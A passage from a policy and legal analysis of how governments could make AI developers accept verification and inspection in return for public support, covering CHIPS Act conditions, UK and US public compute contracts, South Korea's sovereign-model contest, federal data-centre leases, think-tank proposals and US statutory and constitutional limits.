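The same could happen to a contract that gives a government verification access to an AI developer. One administration might negotiate the access as a safety measure, and the next might trade it for equity or a promise to build more data centres. Even a developer that depended on public support could escape inspection this way if it had something the new officials valued more.

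Conditions written into the CHIPS Act survived better than those that existed only in Intel's contract, because Commerce had no power to waive them. Even so, the statutory clawback for late completion remained only formally, because Commerce and Intel agreed on a definition of completion that Intel had already met. A law requiring inspection could fail in the same way if it let officials and recipients decide what counted as an inspection.

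A company released from its conditions can't be sure that the release will last. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal unauthorised or void. Commerce can also amend the share agreement without Intel's consent to comply with changes in federal law. Intel also warned that other public bodies might now seek shares in return for their existing grants, or refuse to give it new ones.

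## What public compute programmes require of their users

Unlike the CHIPS Act, public compute programmes deal directly with people who train AI models. Yet the UK and US programmes require little that would let outsiders check a developer's claims. Users typically have to describe their project, obey the law and share their results. One UK contract also lets the host university request information about the data, software and models on its supercomputer, but not about anything the user trains elsewhere.

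### Capacity and eligible users

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers, companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. It began with £250 million and two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that they ranked 15th and 117th in the world in November 2026, down from 11th and 92nd a year earlier. According to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, Dawn has 1,024 GPUs, the type of chip most often used to train AI models.

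The government has promised more than £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. In January 2026, the UK science department, DSIT, announced £36 million to expand capacity at Cambridge (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). By July, it was also describing a Cambridge supercomputer called Zenith and a planned cloud service (DSIT, 2026). The *Cloud access call* (2026), a pilot for small and medium-sized firms, offered up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project.

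Individual allocations are small compared with the projects that AI verification is meant to cover. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered UK-based researchers and developers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, to be used within six or twelve months. The largest award, spread evenly over six months, would keep about 320 chips busy. The call's total budget of 8 million GPU hours would keep about 910 chips busy for a year. Baker and colleagues' verification scheme covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so any inspection clause in this call would have applied only to training runs below that size.

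Startups can also apply for compute through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* limits each company to 1 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. In its first three months the scheme received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The fund doubled its supply of compute in June. If a startup rejected an inspection duty, plenty of competitors would be willing to take its place, so the government has some bargaining power over young companies.

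The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers and teachers computing time on federal machines and from private suppliers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, August 2025) estimated its capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s, a model of Nvidia GPU. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants, lists 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and many older ones across five federally supported systems.

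Users of the US National AI Research Resource pilot must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Most come from universities and non-profits, but companies may also qualify. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Congress has still not made the programme permanent in law, although a group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so.

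The EU shares supercomputers between its member states through EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Academics, public bodies and companies can apply for free time on them. The EU is adding AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for startups and industry. According to Nagar and Eaves, as of August 2025 it intended to open 15 by 2026 and buy nine new machines, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. It has also planned larger sites called AI gigafactories.

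California's CalCompute was at a much earlier stage. Nagar and Eaves found that the bill behind it, SB-53, set up a commission to study a public computing cluster for startups and researchers but gave no specifics. The commission did not yet have any computing time to withhold. India, Japan and Canada also subsidise computing. India's scheme is a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs, which Nagar and Eaves also described as at an early stage.

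### What a UK user signs

Users accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* by clicking to agree or by logging in to Isambard-AI. The contract binds the user's institution or company and limits use of the machine to the project described in the application. Like most computing contracts, it bans hacking, spam and illegal activity. Its most unusual provision for verification concerns what it calls "Material".

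Material means the software, data and other items a user transfers to Isambard-AI, and any data or results the user derives from them there. A model trained on the machine appears to qualify, as do its training data and code. The user must provide information about this Material when the university reasonably requests it to check compliance with the contract. The university may share details of the project or the Material with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the machine.

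These terms give limited verification access, tied to the approved project. Suppose a company obtains GPU hours for a model that predicts the properties of new materials, and the university suspects that it is instead training a hacking tool. The university could ask what data and software the company uses and compare the answers with the approved project description. If the company refused to answer, it would be breaking its contract.

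The contract does not mention staff interviews, visits to the company's offices or tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. It also gives the university few safety standards to check against. Users must follow UK laws and government guidance on AI, and the EU's AI Act where relevant, but the contract sets no limits of its own on a model's capabilities. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company trained the model it described without confirming that the model was safe.

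The definition of the Material also matters when a company moves a model between public and private machines. If a startup trains a model on rented chips and then uploads it to Isambard-AI for further training, the university can ask about the uploaded version. The definition excludes versions that stayed on the startup's own systems and any version the startup trains privately after downloading the model. A developer could therefore use Isambard-AI for ordinary work and private machines for the work that would interest an inspector.

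The university can act on a suspected breach much faster than the Commerce Department can under the CHIPS Act, where the process for a banned expansion may last 209 days. It may suspend a user as soon as it or UKRI believes the user is breaking the terms, and it can stop a running program to protect the system or other users. For a material breach, it can close the account. UKRI and the responsible government department may also pause projects from the open access call, even without a breach, if urgent national work needs the machine.

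In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring or audits would prevent users from training models in ways that infringed copyright. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that users sign binding agreements, and that evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach could lead to an investigation and the loss of computing time. Her answer did not describe any routine audit, so the programme seems to rely on suspicion arising in some other way, such as from a copyright owner's complaint or unusual activity on the machine.

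The contract also lets the university change the terms in good faith, for example to adapt to new laws, by posting the new terms online. Users accept them by continuing to use the system. A host could probably add a stronger information duty this way, or later remove it, without negotiating with each user, whereas Commerce needed Intel's signature to amend its contract.

### Who audits the money

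UKRI has stronger inspection rights over the University of Bristol than the university has over its users. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, UKRI can inspect financial and other records to check that the university spent the grant properly. UKRI can also appoint someone else to inspect them, demand a statement from an independent auditor, and visit the project team. It can request information about the project's results for seven years after the grant ends.

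These audit rights cover buying and running the supercomputer, and the grant terms expressly exclude users' research projects. An auditor could therefore trace the money that paid for the machine but would have no right under this clause to ask what a company trained on it. The university agrees to the audit because it receives a grant, while its users receive only computing time.

Companies have to disclose some of their spending when they apply. UK subsidy law limits how much the state can contribute to a commercial project, so the open access call required companies to declare all eligible project costs and their past subsidies. Public computing time could cover up to 70% of a small company's costs for industrial research, or 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

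A small company that receives computing time worth £350,000 for industrial research must have total project costs of at least £500,000 and fund the other £150,000 itself. If the work counts as experimental development, total costs must reach about £778,000, so the company's own share rises to roughly £428,000. In both cases, UKRI can see the planned private spending, but only for the supported project. The company does not have to list the other models it is training or the chips it rents to train them.

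Sovereign AI also carries out due diligence on the startups it supports and expects them to obey all applicable laws, including copyright law. Due diligence can cover more of a company than a project budget does. But it normally serves to decide whether to make an award, and would not by itself let officials return six months later to examine a new training run.

### Open results and commercial secrecy

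Isambard-AI's users must make their results freely available and may not use the machine commercially. Publication lets outsiders examine some of the work without a special right of access. But users can leave failed experiments, intermediate versions of a model and details of its training data out of a published paper, and the contract does not expressly require them to publish model weights. Requiring publication is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, and it would deter companies that might accept a confidential inspection.

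The commercial ban is also hard to reconcile with the UK's plans for startups. Sovereign AI promotes the same national resource as a way for companies to build products and compete globally. The standard terms let users keep their intellectual property but say that research on Isambard-AI must not be for private or commercial gain. Users from the open access call also receive award terms from UKRI, and similar documents for startups may resolve the conflict. A government that wants to inspect commercial developers would do better to drop the publication requirement and promise to keep what it learns confidential.

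According to Nagar and Eaves, companies could use the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers free of charge if they committed to publishing the results. That condition suits a company doing joint research with a university, but a developer whose main asset is an unpublished model would usually rather pay for private computing.

### What the US pilot asks for

Applicants to the US pilot write a proposal of less than three pages. They describe their scientific goal, the models, software and datasets they need, and how they calculated the amount of computing they need. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee matches the successful ones to suitable machines. Users then have up to 12 months to finish, compared with six months in the earlier *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. They must report their progress and make their research products openly available. The programme lists project leaders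 and their allocations on its website.

A verifier could use some of this information. If a team requested 50,000 GPU hours to fine-tune a medical model, officials could compare that estimate with the machine's logs. But in their guide, Dahan and colleagues present the calculation as a way to judge requests, and do not mention comparing it with later use or inspecting models or training records.

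Individual machines can have further rules. For instance, the NSF's ACCESS programme allocates some of the same computers, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to keep accurate details on file. The policy also warns that users may lose access if they break the rules and that illegal activity will be reported to the authorities.

The table compares the UK and US conditions by type. The UK column combines conditions from the Isambard-AI contract and the 2026 open access call, and the US column follows Dahan and colleagues' guide.

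| Type of condition | UK AI Research Resource | US pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | Approved project only; no illegal or commercial use | AI research or teaching, finished within 12 months |
| Reporting | Information about Material on request | Progress reports; allocation listed publicly |
| Open release | Results freely available | Research products openly available |
| Security | Export controls; data only from approved locations; users protect their accounts and Material | Citizenship rules for a few machines; applicants declare restricted code and data |
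| Legal compliance | AI, copyright, data protection and subsidy law, among others | No general list in the guide |
| Audit of spending | Companies declare project costs; UKRI can inspect the host's grant records | None in the guide |
| Inspection of models or training | Information about Material, but no routine inspection | None in the guide |
| Reach into privately funded work | Project costs and past subsidies only | None in the guide |

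The security conditions mainly stop unauthorised people from using the machines or receiving controlled technology. Bristol also makes users responsible for securing their Material, which would include a trained model. But the contract does not specify how companies must protect the model weights they download, which are the copies a thief would most likely target.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

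South Korea has gone further than the UK or US in examining the models that its public support helps create. In June 2025, according to the technology newsletter SemiAnalysis, the government announced a project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other AI products. The state supplied chips to competing teams, which had to pass an evaluation at each stage to stay in the contest.

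Five teams entered the first stage: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Two public bodies, one for the IT industry and one for telecommunications standards, oversaw the contest. The Investor reported that they assessed both technical quality and originality, because the project aimed to produce models that Korean teams had trained from scratch. A team that adapted a foreign model might get better results for less money, but the country would still depend on foreign technology.

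The science ministry published the results on 15 January 2026. It had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. NC AI's combined score from benchmark tests, experts and users was too low, according to Venture Square. Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of the country's largest web portal, was eliminated for a different reason. LG AI Research came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced.

The state programme eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the strongest candidates, because of how the company had built its model. At the ministry's briefing, officials said the model failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement because of the weights of its encoder, a component that converts inputs such as images into numbers that the rest of the model can process (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). Digital Today described training from scratch as the deciding factor in how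 the evaluators judged independence.

It is easier to show that a team has broken this kind of condition than to show that it has complied. Evaluators who have a model's weights can compare them with those of published models without visiting the developer, and a close match is strong evidence of copying. Finding no match doesn't establish that the team trained every part itself, because evaluators may not have compared the right model. To check that, they would want training logs, intermediate versions and records of computing use, which are much the same records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to sample.

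The ministry gave teams ten days to object. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the evaluation had not taken Naver's explanation into account. The ministry was considering different standards and a new allocation of points for training from scratch in the second round, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). It would have been better for the ministry to settle those details before the first round, because developers commonly reuse components and "from scratch" could refer to the whole system, its main language model or only the final training. Developers facing a verification duty would need to know in advance which parts of a model the duty covers and what evidence would satisfy it.

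After two teams were eliminated, the ministry opened a second-chance round to recruit one more, Digital Today reported. Eliminated teams could apply. But three days after the results, The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao were not considering applying. Many in the industry thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk of failing again. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) had reported that one new team was expected to join the three remaining teams. The ministry planned to finish the second evaluation in June or July.

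The contest shows that a government can make support depend on facts about a model's training, and that it will sometimes enforce such a condition against a prominent company. It did not give the evaluators a general power to look for other models that the teams were training. They did have to look beyond state-supported work when they asked where the encoder came from, but they could ask because the team had put it in the model it submitted. The same test would not have covered a separate model that a team trained with private money and kept out of the contest.

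### Who depends on whom

The leading US developers take part in the American pilot as suppliers. Dahan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies providing access to models, and Microsoft among those providing cloud computing. When the pilot had made just over 340 awards, UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reported that the NSF had invested $30 million and that private industry was contributing another $80 million a year in goods and services. An NSF threat to cut off computing time would have little effect on a company that was donating services to the same programme.

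Losing suppliers, on the other hand, would harm the pilot. In January 2026 the offers from Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon and Google were on pause. If the NSF made verification access a condition of taking part, a developer could stop donating, and researchers who used its models would lose that donated access. Being listed as a partner may help a company's reputation, but probably not enough to persuade it to open its training records.

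Information can flow from public researchers to the developers, because the pilot's committee that matches projects to machines includes representatives of every supplier. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the programme to hide their proposals from the private partners. The applicants' guide describes no way for the public side to examine the suppliers' own models.

In the UK, the partners are mostly hardware companies. The government's page *AI Research Resource* (2025, updated August 2026) lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia alongside public bodies and the two host universities. None of them is primarily a developer of frontier models. Universities are the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions in the period that government consultants evaluated, according to Salmon.

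Companies can get computing power outside public programmes. Salmon also describes a report by the consultancy Technopolis, which found that companies make heavy use of commercial clouds and estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of UK demand for advanced computing. The true share may be lower, because the survey behind the report probably overrepresented existing users of the national machines. Technopolis expects UK demand to reach 1.1 trillion GPU hours a year by 2031, up from between 33 and 40 billion now, so public supply would have to grow about thirtyfold to keep its share.

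Public programmes also struggle to buy the computing that the largest developers use. In January 2026, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most advanced capacity, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted the agency to offer researchers broad access to the level just below. This is a sensible aim for a science agency, but the pilot is therefore unlikely to offer a leading developer anything that the developer could not buy in larger quantities.

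Startups are in a weaker position because many of the companies applying to Sovereign AI want to train models and run experiments that they would struggle to pay for. Some say they are building frontier models. A government could ask them for verification access and expect many to agree. It would learn about companies that might become important, though few of them now train systems on the scale that most concerns safety researchers.

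South Korea is a partial exception, because some of its largest technology companies competed for state support. But the state could still choose a company that had failed its test. Naver Cloud was eliminated in January 2026, in a round that SK Telecom survived. In September the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to develop a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026).

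## Proposals to tie public support to inspection of AI developers

The leading AI developers can buy more computing time than a public programme could give them, but they also need land, electricity and permits, which are harder to get quickly. Governments have a lot of influence over all three. The main American proposals for conditions on AI support therefore concern the building of data centres, and one of them was official policy for six months.

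### Federal land in return for model testing

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land that companies could lease to build data centres capable of training state-of-the-art models. Agencies would try to issue all the construction permits by the end of 2025. Tenants would get a suitable site and a faster start, but they would pay market rent and all other costs, including those of environmental reviews.

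Each applicant for a site had to describe the frontier training it planned to do there and propose security measures, including rules on who and what could enter. The departments would weigh safety and security as one of 16 selection criteria, so a company could improve its chances by offering more in these areas.

The order then listed ten subjects for the leases to cover. Tenants had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the security of model weights, and report who was investing in the project. They had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of their models for national-security and other significant risks. Tenants also had to help the government with "regularly recurring assessments" of the models' implications for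 national security.

The testing term covered any model that a company built, obtained, changed, ran or kept at the federal site, or handled while working there. Suppose a developer trains model A on federal land. It trains model B on its own land but runs it for customers from the federal site, and it keeps model C entirely on private machines. The government could ask to evaluate A and B but not C. This is wider than ordinary project-bound access because it includes models trained elsewhere and run at the site. A developer could still avoid evaluation of its most sensitive work by keeping it off the site.

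The term had other weaknesses. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no enforceable duties, and model evaluations would not have revealed undeclared training runs. The data centre's owner or operator had to sign, but the order allowed other firms to work at the site, so a cloud company could have signed while the developer renting its chips did not. A carefully written lease could have closed that gap by requiring the cloud company to bind its customers.

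The order's penalties were also uneven. It required the Defense Department to write regulations within a year on protecting computing hardware, with "appropriate penalties", and required the Energy Department to impose much the same rules as far as the law allowed. It set no penalty for a tenant that refused an evaluation, so the consequences would have depended on the lease. Each department could also leave out a term it judged outside its authority or against the public interest.

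### What federal sites require now

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), also offers federal land and adds financial support, which the Commerce Department was told to arrange and which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Unlike the revoked order, the new order does not require companies to let the government test their models in return.

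The Energy Department had not yet tried the testing term. In April 2025, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) named 16 possible sites, and the lease terms it suggested concerned costs and liabilities. According to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), the department chose four of these sites the day after the revocation: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited proposals for them between 9 September and 31 October, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

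The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers long leases on about 245 acres at Oak Ridge. Applicants must fund the projects themselves, according to the department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. The request's terms let officials enter the property "at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency", for any purpose consistent with the tenant's permitted use. An official walking through a data hall could count server racks and compare them with an inventory of chips. But the right to enter does not by itself let officials log in to the machines, read training records or interview engineers.

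The conditions on foreign influence go much further into the tenant's affairs. Only companies organised in the United States, with majority domestic ownership and control, may apply. They must disclose foreign connections and update those disclosures within 15 business days of learning of a change. The possible lease clauses also require advance notice of certain joint ventures, debts and investments linked to foreign countries of concern, and of any change to the board of directors. The department can keep reviewing the project for the life of the lease, demand more information and share what it finds with other agencies. If it finds a risk that the tenant can't sufficiently reduce, it may end the lease, and the tenant cannot appeal against the review decision.

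These clauses show that a federal landlord can ask for continuing information about a whole company, not only about what happens on the land. A future government could use the same structure for verification access by asking about training runs and model security instead of investors and directors, while keeping the ongoing review and the threat of termination.

That threat is severe because a tenant whose lease ends must remove its buildings and restore the land at its own expense, unless the government decides to keep the buildings without paying for them. The tenant therefore has more to lose as it builds, unlike with a grant, where the funder has less left to withhold after each payment. The department expects AI data centres at Oak Ridge to operate for ten years or more, so its leverage could last that long. Officials might still hesitate to shut a large data centre over a disputed inspection,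 particularly if they had wanted it built.

The Oak Ridge document is an invitation to bid, not a signed lease. Its general lease requirements do not include model evaluations, but the department described the requirements as non-exhaustive, and negotiators could add others.

The department can also lend up to 80% of the eligible cost of some energy projects, including infrastructure that supports data centres, and it monitors borrowers until they repay. But the law restricts these loans for projects that already receive other federal support, including land leased below market value. This makes it harder for the department to combine cheap land and a cheap loan into an offer large enough to persuade developers to grant wider access.

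### Faster building in return for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a different exchange when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025. IFP wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies can quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. It would also prioritise orders for gas turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industrial supply for national defence.

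In return, AI and computing firms would commit to security strong enough to resist foreign governments. IFP argues that the market will not produce this level of security by itself, because a developer that spends heavily on protection against the best state-backed hackers may fall behind competitors that do not. If the government rewards security with faster construction, the more secure firm is no longer at a disadvantage.

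IFP names existing standards that the government could adapt, including the highest tier of the Defense Department's rules for contractors and the high-impact level of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. It concedes that these standards would not fully protect AI data centres from the most capable attackers. It therefore wants officials to help companies directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring and penetration testing, in which authorised hackers try to break in.

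Officials who did this work would learn a lot about how a developer protects its models but not necessarily what it trains, and verification access is meant to reveal both. A company could meet every security standard while running a secret training project, and strong security would make the project harder for outsiders to discover. IFP's description of the zones also does not specify who would certify that a company had kept its commitments or what it would lose by breaking them. A turbine that has already arrived is hard to take back, so the government would need some later benefit to withhold, such as approval for the next phase of construction.

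### Conditions on support that already exists

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, holds that the government already gives these companies too much. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* asks Congress first to repeal federal tax breaks and subsidies for AI firms, and then to attach binding conditions to federal support for data centres. The conditions would apply to grants, loans, tax breaks, expedited permits and federally backed infrastructure.

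Its enforcement terms are stricter than those in the other American proposals. All assistance would come with "automatic, proportional clawbacks", and the government would check compliance against independent data rather than a company's own statements. Officials would use unemployment insurance wage records to check promises about jobs, and audited utility invoices to check promises about energy costs. A company that repeatedly broke the terms would lose its support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more.

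If a company receives a $100 million tax break for promising 200 permanent jobs and wage records show 150, a proportional clawback would recover $25 million. Under the CHIPS Act expansion ban, expanding slightly beyond the limit can cost a recipient its whole award, which may make officials reluctant to act. A smaller penalty is easier to impose, and an automatic one leaves officials less room to forgive a breach. They could still agree to redefine the promise, as Commerce and Intel did when they changed the meaning of project completion. Proportionality is harder to apply to inspection because there is no obvious way to calculate what fraction of a duty a developer has broken by turning inspectors away once.

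AI Now's list covers energy, water, labour, ownership and finance. Companies would have to pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure that serves them, stop using diesel generators, hire local staff and disclose their ultimate parent companies. Their executives could not earn more than $5 million a year until Congress passed comprehensive rules on data centres. The list does not cover training runs, model weights or the dangers of particular models.

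Data centres would report their energy use every month, which could help a verifier. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the operator reported nearly that much while the developer declared almost no activity, officials would have reason to ask what the chips were doing. The energy figures would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

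AI Now also wants limits and penalties to apply to the parent company across all its subsidiaries and joint ventures, so that a firm cannot escape them by moving a data centre into a new company. An inspection duty would need to apply as broadly to stop a developer from taking public support through one subsidiary and training its main models in another.

### Chips and research money

Governments can also make the supply of chips conditional on safety rules abroad. Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply chain to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI proposes an international agency that would monitor national rules. Countries could import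 advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory systems.

These proposals apply the condition to states. A developer would deal with its own national regulator, and the international agency would check whether that regulator's rules were good enough. The proposals also offer permission to buy chips at the normal price, which is trade policy and only loosely comparable to a subsidy. The advantage is that developers replace their chips as better ones appear, so a supplier can keep asking for compliance after the first delivery. The leverage disappears if a country can make competitive chips itself, and it does little to constrain developers in the countries that control the supply.

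Research funding could carry similar duties, but there is little sign of a detailed proposal to make grants conditional on consent to inspection. Funders already audit how universities spend grant money, as UKRI can do with Bristol's supercomputer grant. Inspection would extend this practice to new records.

IFP proposes research prizes that would require evidence about the winning models. One prize would reward open-source models that are reliable, have little potential for misuse and come with "positive proof that they have no back doors", meaning hidden changes that alter a model's behaviour. The same submission acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to detect back doors, so the prize would pay researchers to invent one. The timing also favours the funder, because the government would pay only after seeing the proof. But the method suits models that developers are willing to publish,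 and the leading developers keep their best models private.

### How many proposals ask for inspection

None of the three American policy proposals explicitly requires AI developers to accept inspection. IFP's zones would require security, and AI Now's conditions mainly cover disclosure and conduct on matters other than AI models. Biden's order combined security, testing and disclosure, and came closest to verification access. Of the American documents, only the Oak Ridge invitation contains an express right of entry, which is a landlord's right to enter the property.

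| Terms | Support offered | What the company must do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141, revoked in July 2025 | Federal land and faster permits | Meet security standards; allow model evaluations; report investors | AI Safety Institute, with the Defense and Energy departments | Penalties for failing to protect hardware; otherwise left to the lease |
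| Oak Ridge invitation | Federal land | Meet site security rules; admit officials to the property; disclose foreign ties | Energy Department | Measures to reduce the risk, or termination |
| Special Compute Zones | Faster permits, priority for equipment, finance for power plants | Protect AI systems against foreign states | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Now's conditions | Existing federal support | Report on energy, water, labour and ownership; meet standards on each | A federal agency, using independent data | Proportional clawback, then loss of all support |

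A government could create a reasonable inspection duty by combining the model testing in Biden's order, the continuing review in the Oak Ridge terms and AI Now's refusal to accept a company's own word. It would still have to add access to training logs and computing records, which none of the three provides.

### Objections to conditions

The most common complaint is that conditions slow construction. Trump's order made it a priority to speed up construction "by easing Federal regulatory burdens", and Biden's order had imposed several. Its tenants had to obtain enough new clean power to match their data centre's consumption hour by hour, buy American-made chips or plan to, and offer spare computing capacity to startups. Finding the clean power could easily have delayed a project. Evaluating a model would not have delayed construction, because it could wait until the machines were running.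 An inspection duty therefore causes less delay than many conditions that governments attach to data centres. It would probably be wise to propose it separately from them, because Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the testing requirement along with the energy rules.

Security requirements are more likely to cause delay because they affect how a company designs and staffs its buildings. IFP replies that faster permits would compensate, but it does not estimate how long the security work or the permits would take. Conditions on support could also affect whether a project needs an environmental review. Under Trump's order, federal financial assistance does not require one if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses the assistance, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control when the assistance covers less than half of a project's cost. A condition that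 let officials direct what happens in a data centre might weaken that presumption. A right to look at records should be less likely to do so, since the company would still make the decisions.

Conditions may also favour firms rich enough to refuse them. Under Biden's order, a wealthy developer could have built on private land and avoided testing, while a poorer rival accepted testing to get a site. Governments can reduce this problem by offering benefits that are hard to buy. If officials moved one company's turbines up the queue, as IFP suggests, even a rich developer outside the zone would wait longer for its own. This works only while equipment is scarce.

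AI Now worries that conditions make bad subsidies seem justified, and says its own list "should not be used to justify additional federal funding". Attaching conditions only to support that companies already receive, such as the 2025 tax rule that lets them deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment at once, would partly address this concern. But if Congress followed AI Now's first recommendation and repealed that support, it could no longer offer it in exchange for access and would have to require inspection by law. People who think such a law is unlikely may therefore accept the subsidies as a way to get inspection, while those who expect one have little reason to defend them.

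AI Now and IFP also disagree about what the government should be allowed to offer. AI Now would forbid expedited federal approvals that bypass local and state authorities. IFP recommends federal land partly because local control there is limited, so the same bargain could not satisfy both.

Finally, inspection might burden small laboratories and miss the largest developers. This is a real risk in public compute programmes, where the users are mostly small. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost at least $300,000, a large share of the £400,000 maximum that a small firm could get from the UK's cloud pilot. Support for data centres, by contrast, favours large companies. Only very large companies would be interested in a 5-gigawatt zone, and few small laboratories need 100 megawatts of their own. To help smaller firms compete, Biden's order required the departments,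 where they could, to choose at least one qualified bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations. Even so, it is better to attach an inspection duty aimed at the leading developers to land and power than to free computing time, provided that the duty also binds developers who rent space in someone else's data centre.

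## Legal limits on buying consent to inspection

A US agency needs authority from Congress to put an inspection duty into a lease, a grant or an allocation of computing time, and the duty must respect the recipient's constitutional rights. Access limited to the supported project meets both requirements fairly easily, but firm-wide access is much less certain to meet them. No court appears to have ruled on a clause that gives inspectors access to an AI developer's privately funded training.

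### What Congress has authorised

Congress gave the Commerce Department unusual freedom in writing CHIPS Act contracts, allowing agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate", according to the text of the law on GovInfo. Commerce could therefore put an inspection clause in Intel's contract without a specific instruction from Congress. But the power covers only the department's work under the chapter on semiconductors. A clause about a chipmaker's plants in China fits that purpose, but it would be hard to connect a clause about any language models it trains.

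The statute, available on GovInfo, also exempts the Commerce Secretary's functions under the expansion ban from the usual rulemaking procedures and the usual law on court review of agencies. Recipients could probably still bring constitutional claims. A legislature that wanted to enforce an inspection duty quickly could copy this exemption, though developers would have good reason to resist it.

Agencies have less freedom to set inspection terms in ordinary grants, because the federal grant rules in eCFR's *Post Federal Award Requirements* forbid them to impose any access requirement beyond those in the rules. The rules let the funding agency, inspectors general and the head of the Government Accountability Office see any records "pertinent to the Federal award", visit sites and interview staff. These rights last as long as the recipient keeps the records, normally at least three years after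 its final financial report.

Suppose a developer receives a $20 million grant to study hidden behaviour in its models. Inspectors could read the logs of every experiment charged to the grant and question the engineers who ran them. If the developer used a privately trained model in those experiments, some of that model's records would arguably be pertinent too. The inspectors could not inspect the rest of the developer's training, and the agency could not simply add a clause to the grant allowing it.

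Agencies have some ways around this bar. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the grant rules, lets agencies depart from them if a statute requires it or OMB approves. Agencies can also choose whether to apply the rules to for-profit companies. Some use "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the ordinary grant system. The Energy Department's rule for these agreements, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Access to records*, gives the department an "unfettered right" of timely access to documents, but again only those pertinent to the award. An agency that wants firm-wide access would be much safer with a statute that expressly provides for it.

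A court can strike down a funding condition entirely if the agency exceeded its authority in imposing it. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health tried to cap the overhead costs it reimburses at 15%, for both current and new grants. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, unanimously rejected the cap in January 2026 because it violated a statute and the agency's own procedures, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*.

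### Where the funded programme ends

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to pressure someone into giving up a constitutional right, even with authority from Congress. The doctrine is hard to apply because every funding condition requires something of the recipient, who can always turn down the money. In cases about speech, the Supreme Court has asked whether a condition defines what the government is paying for or controls what the recipient does outside the funded programme.

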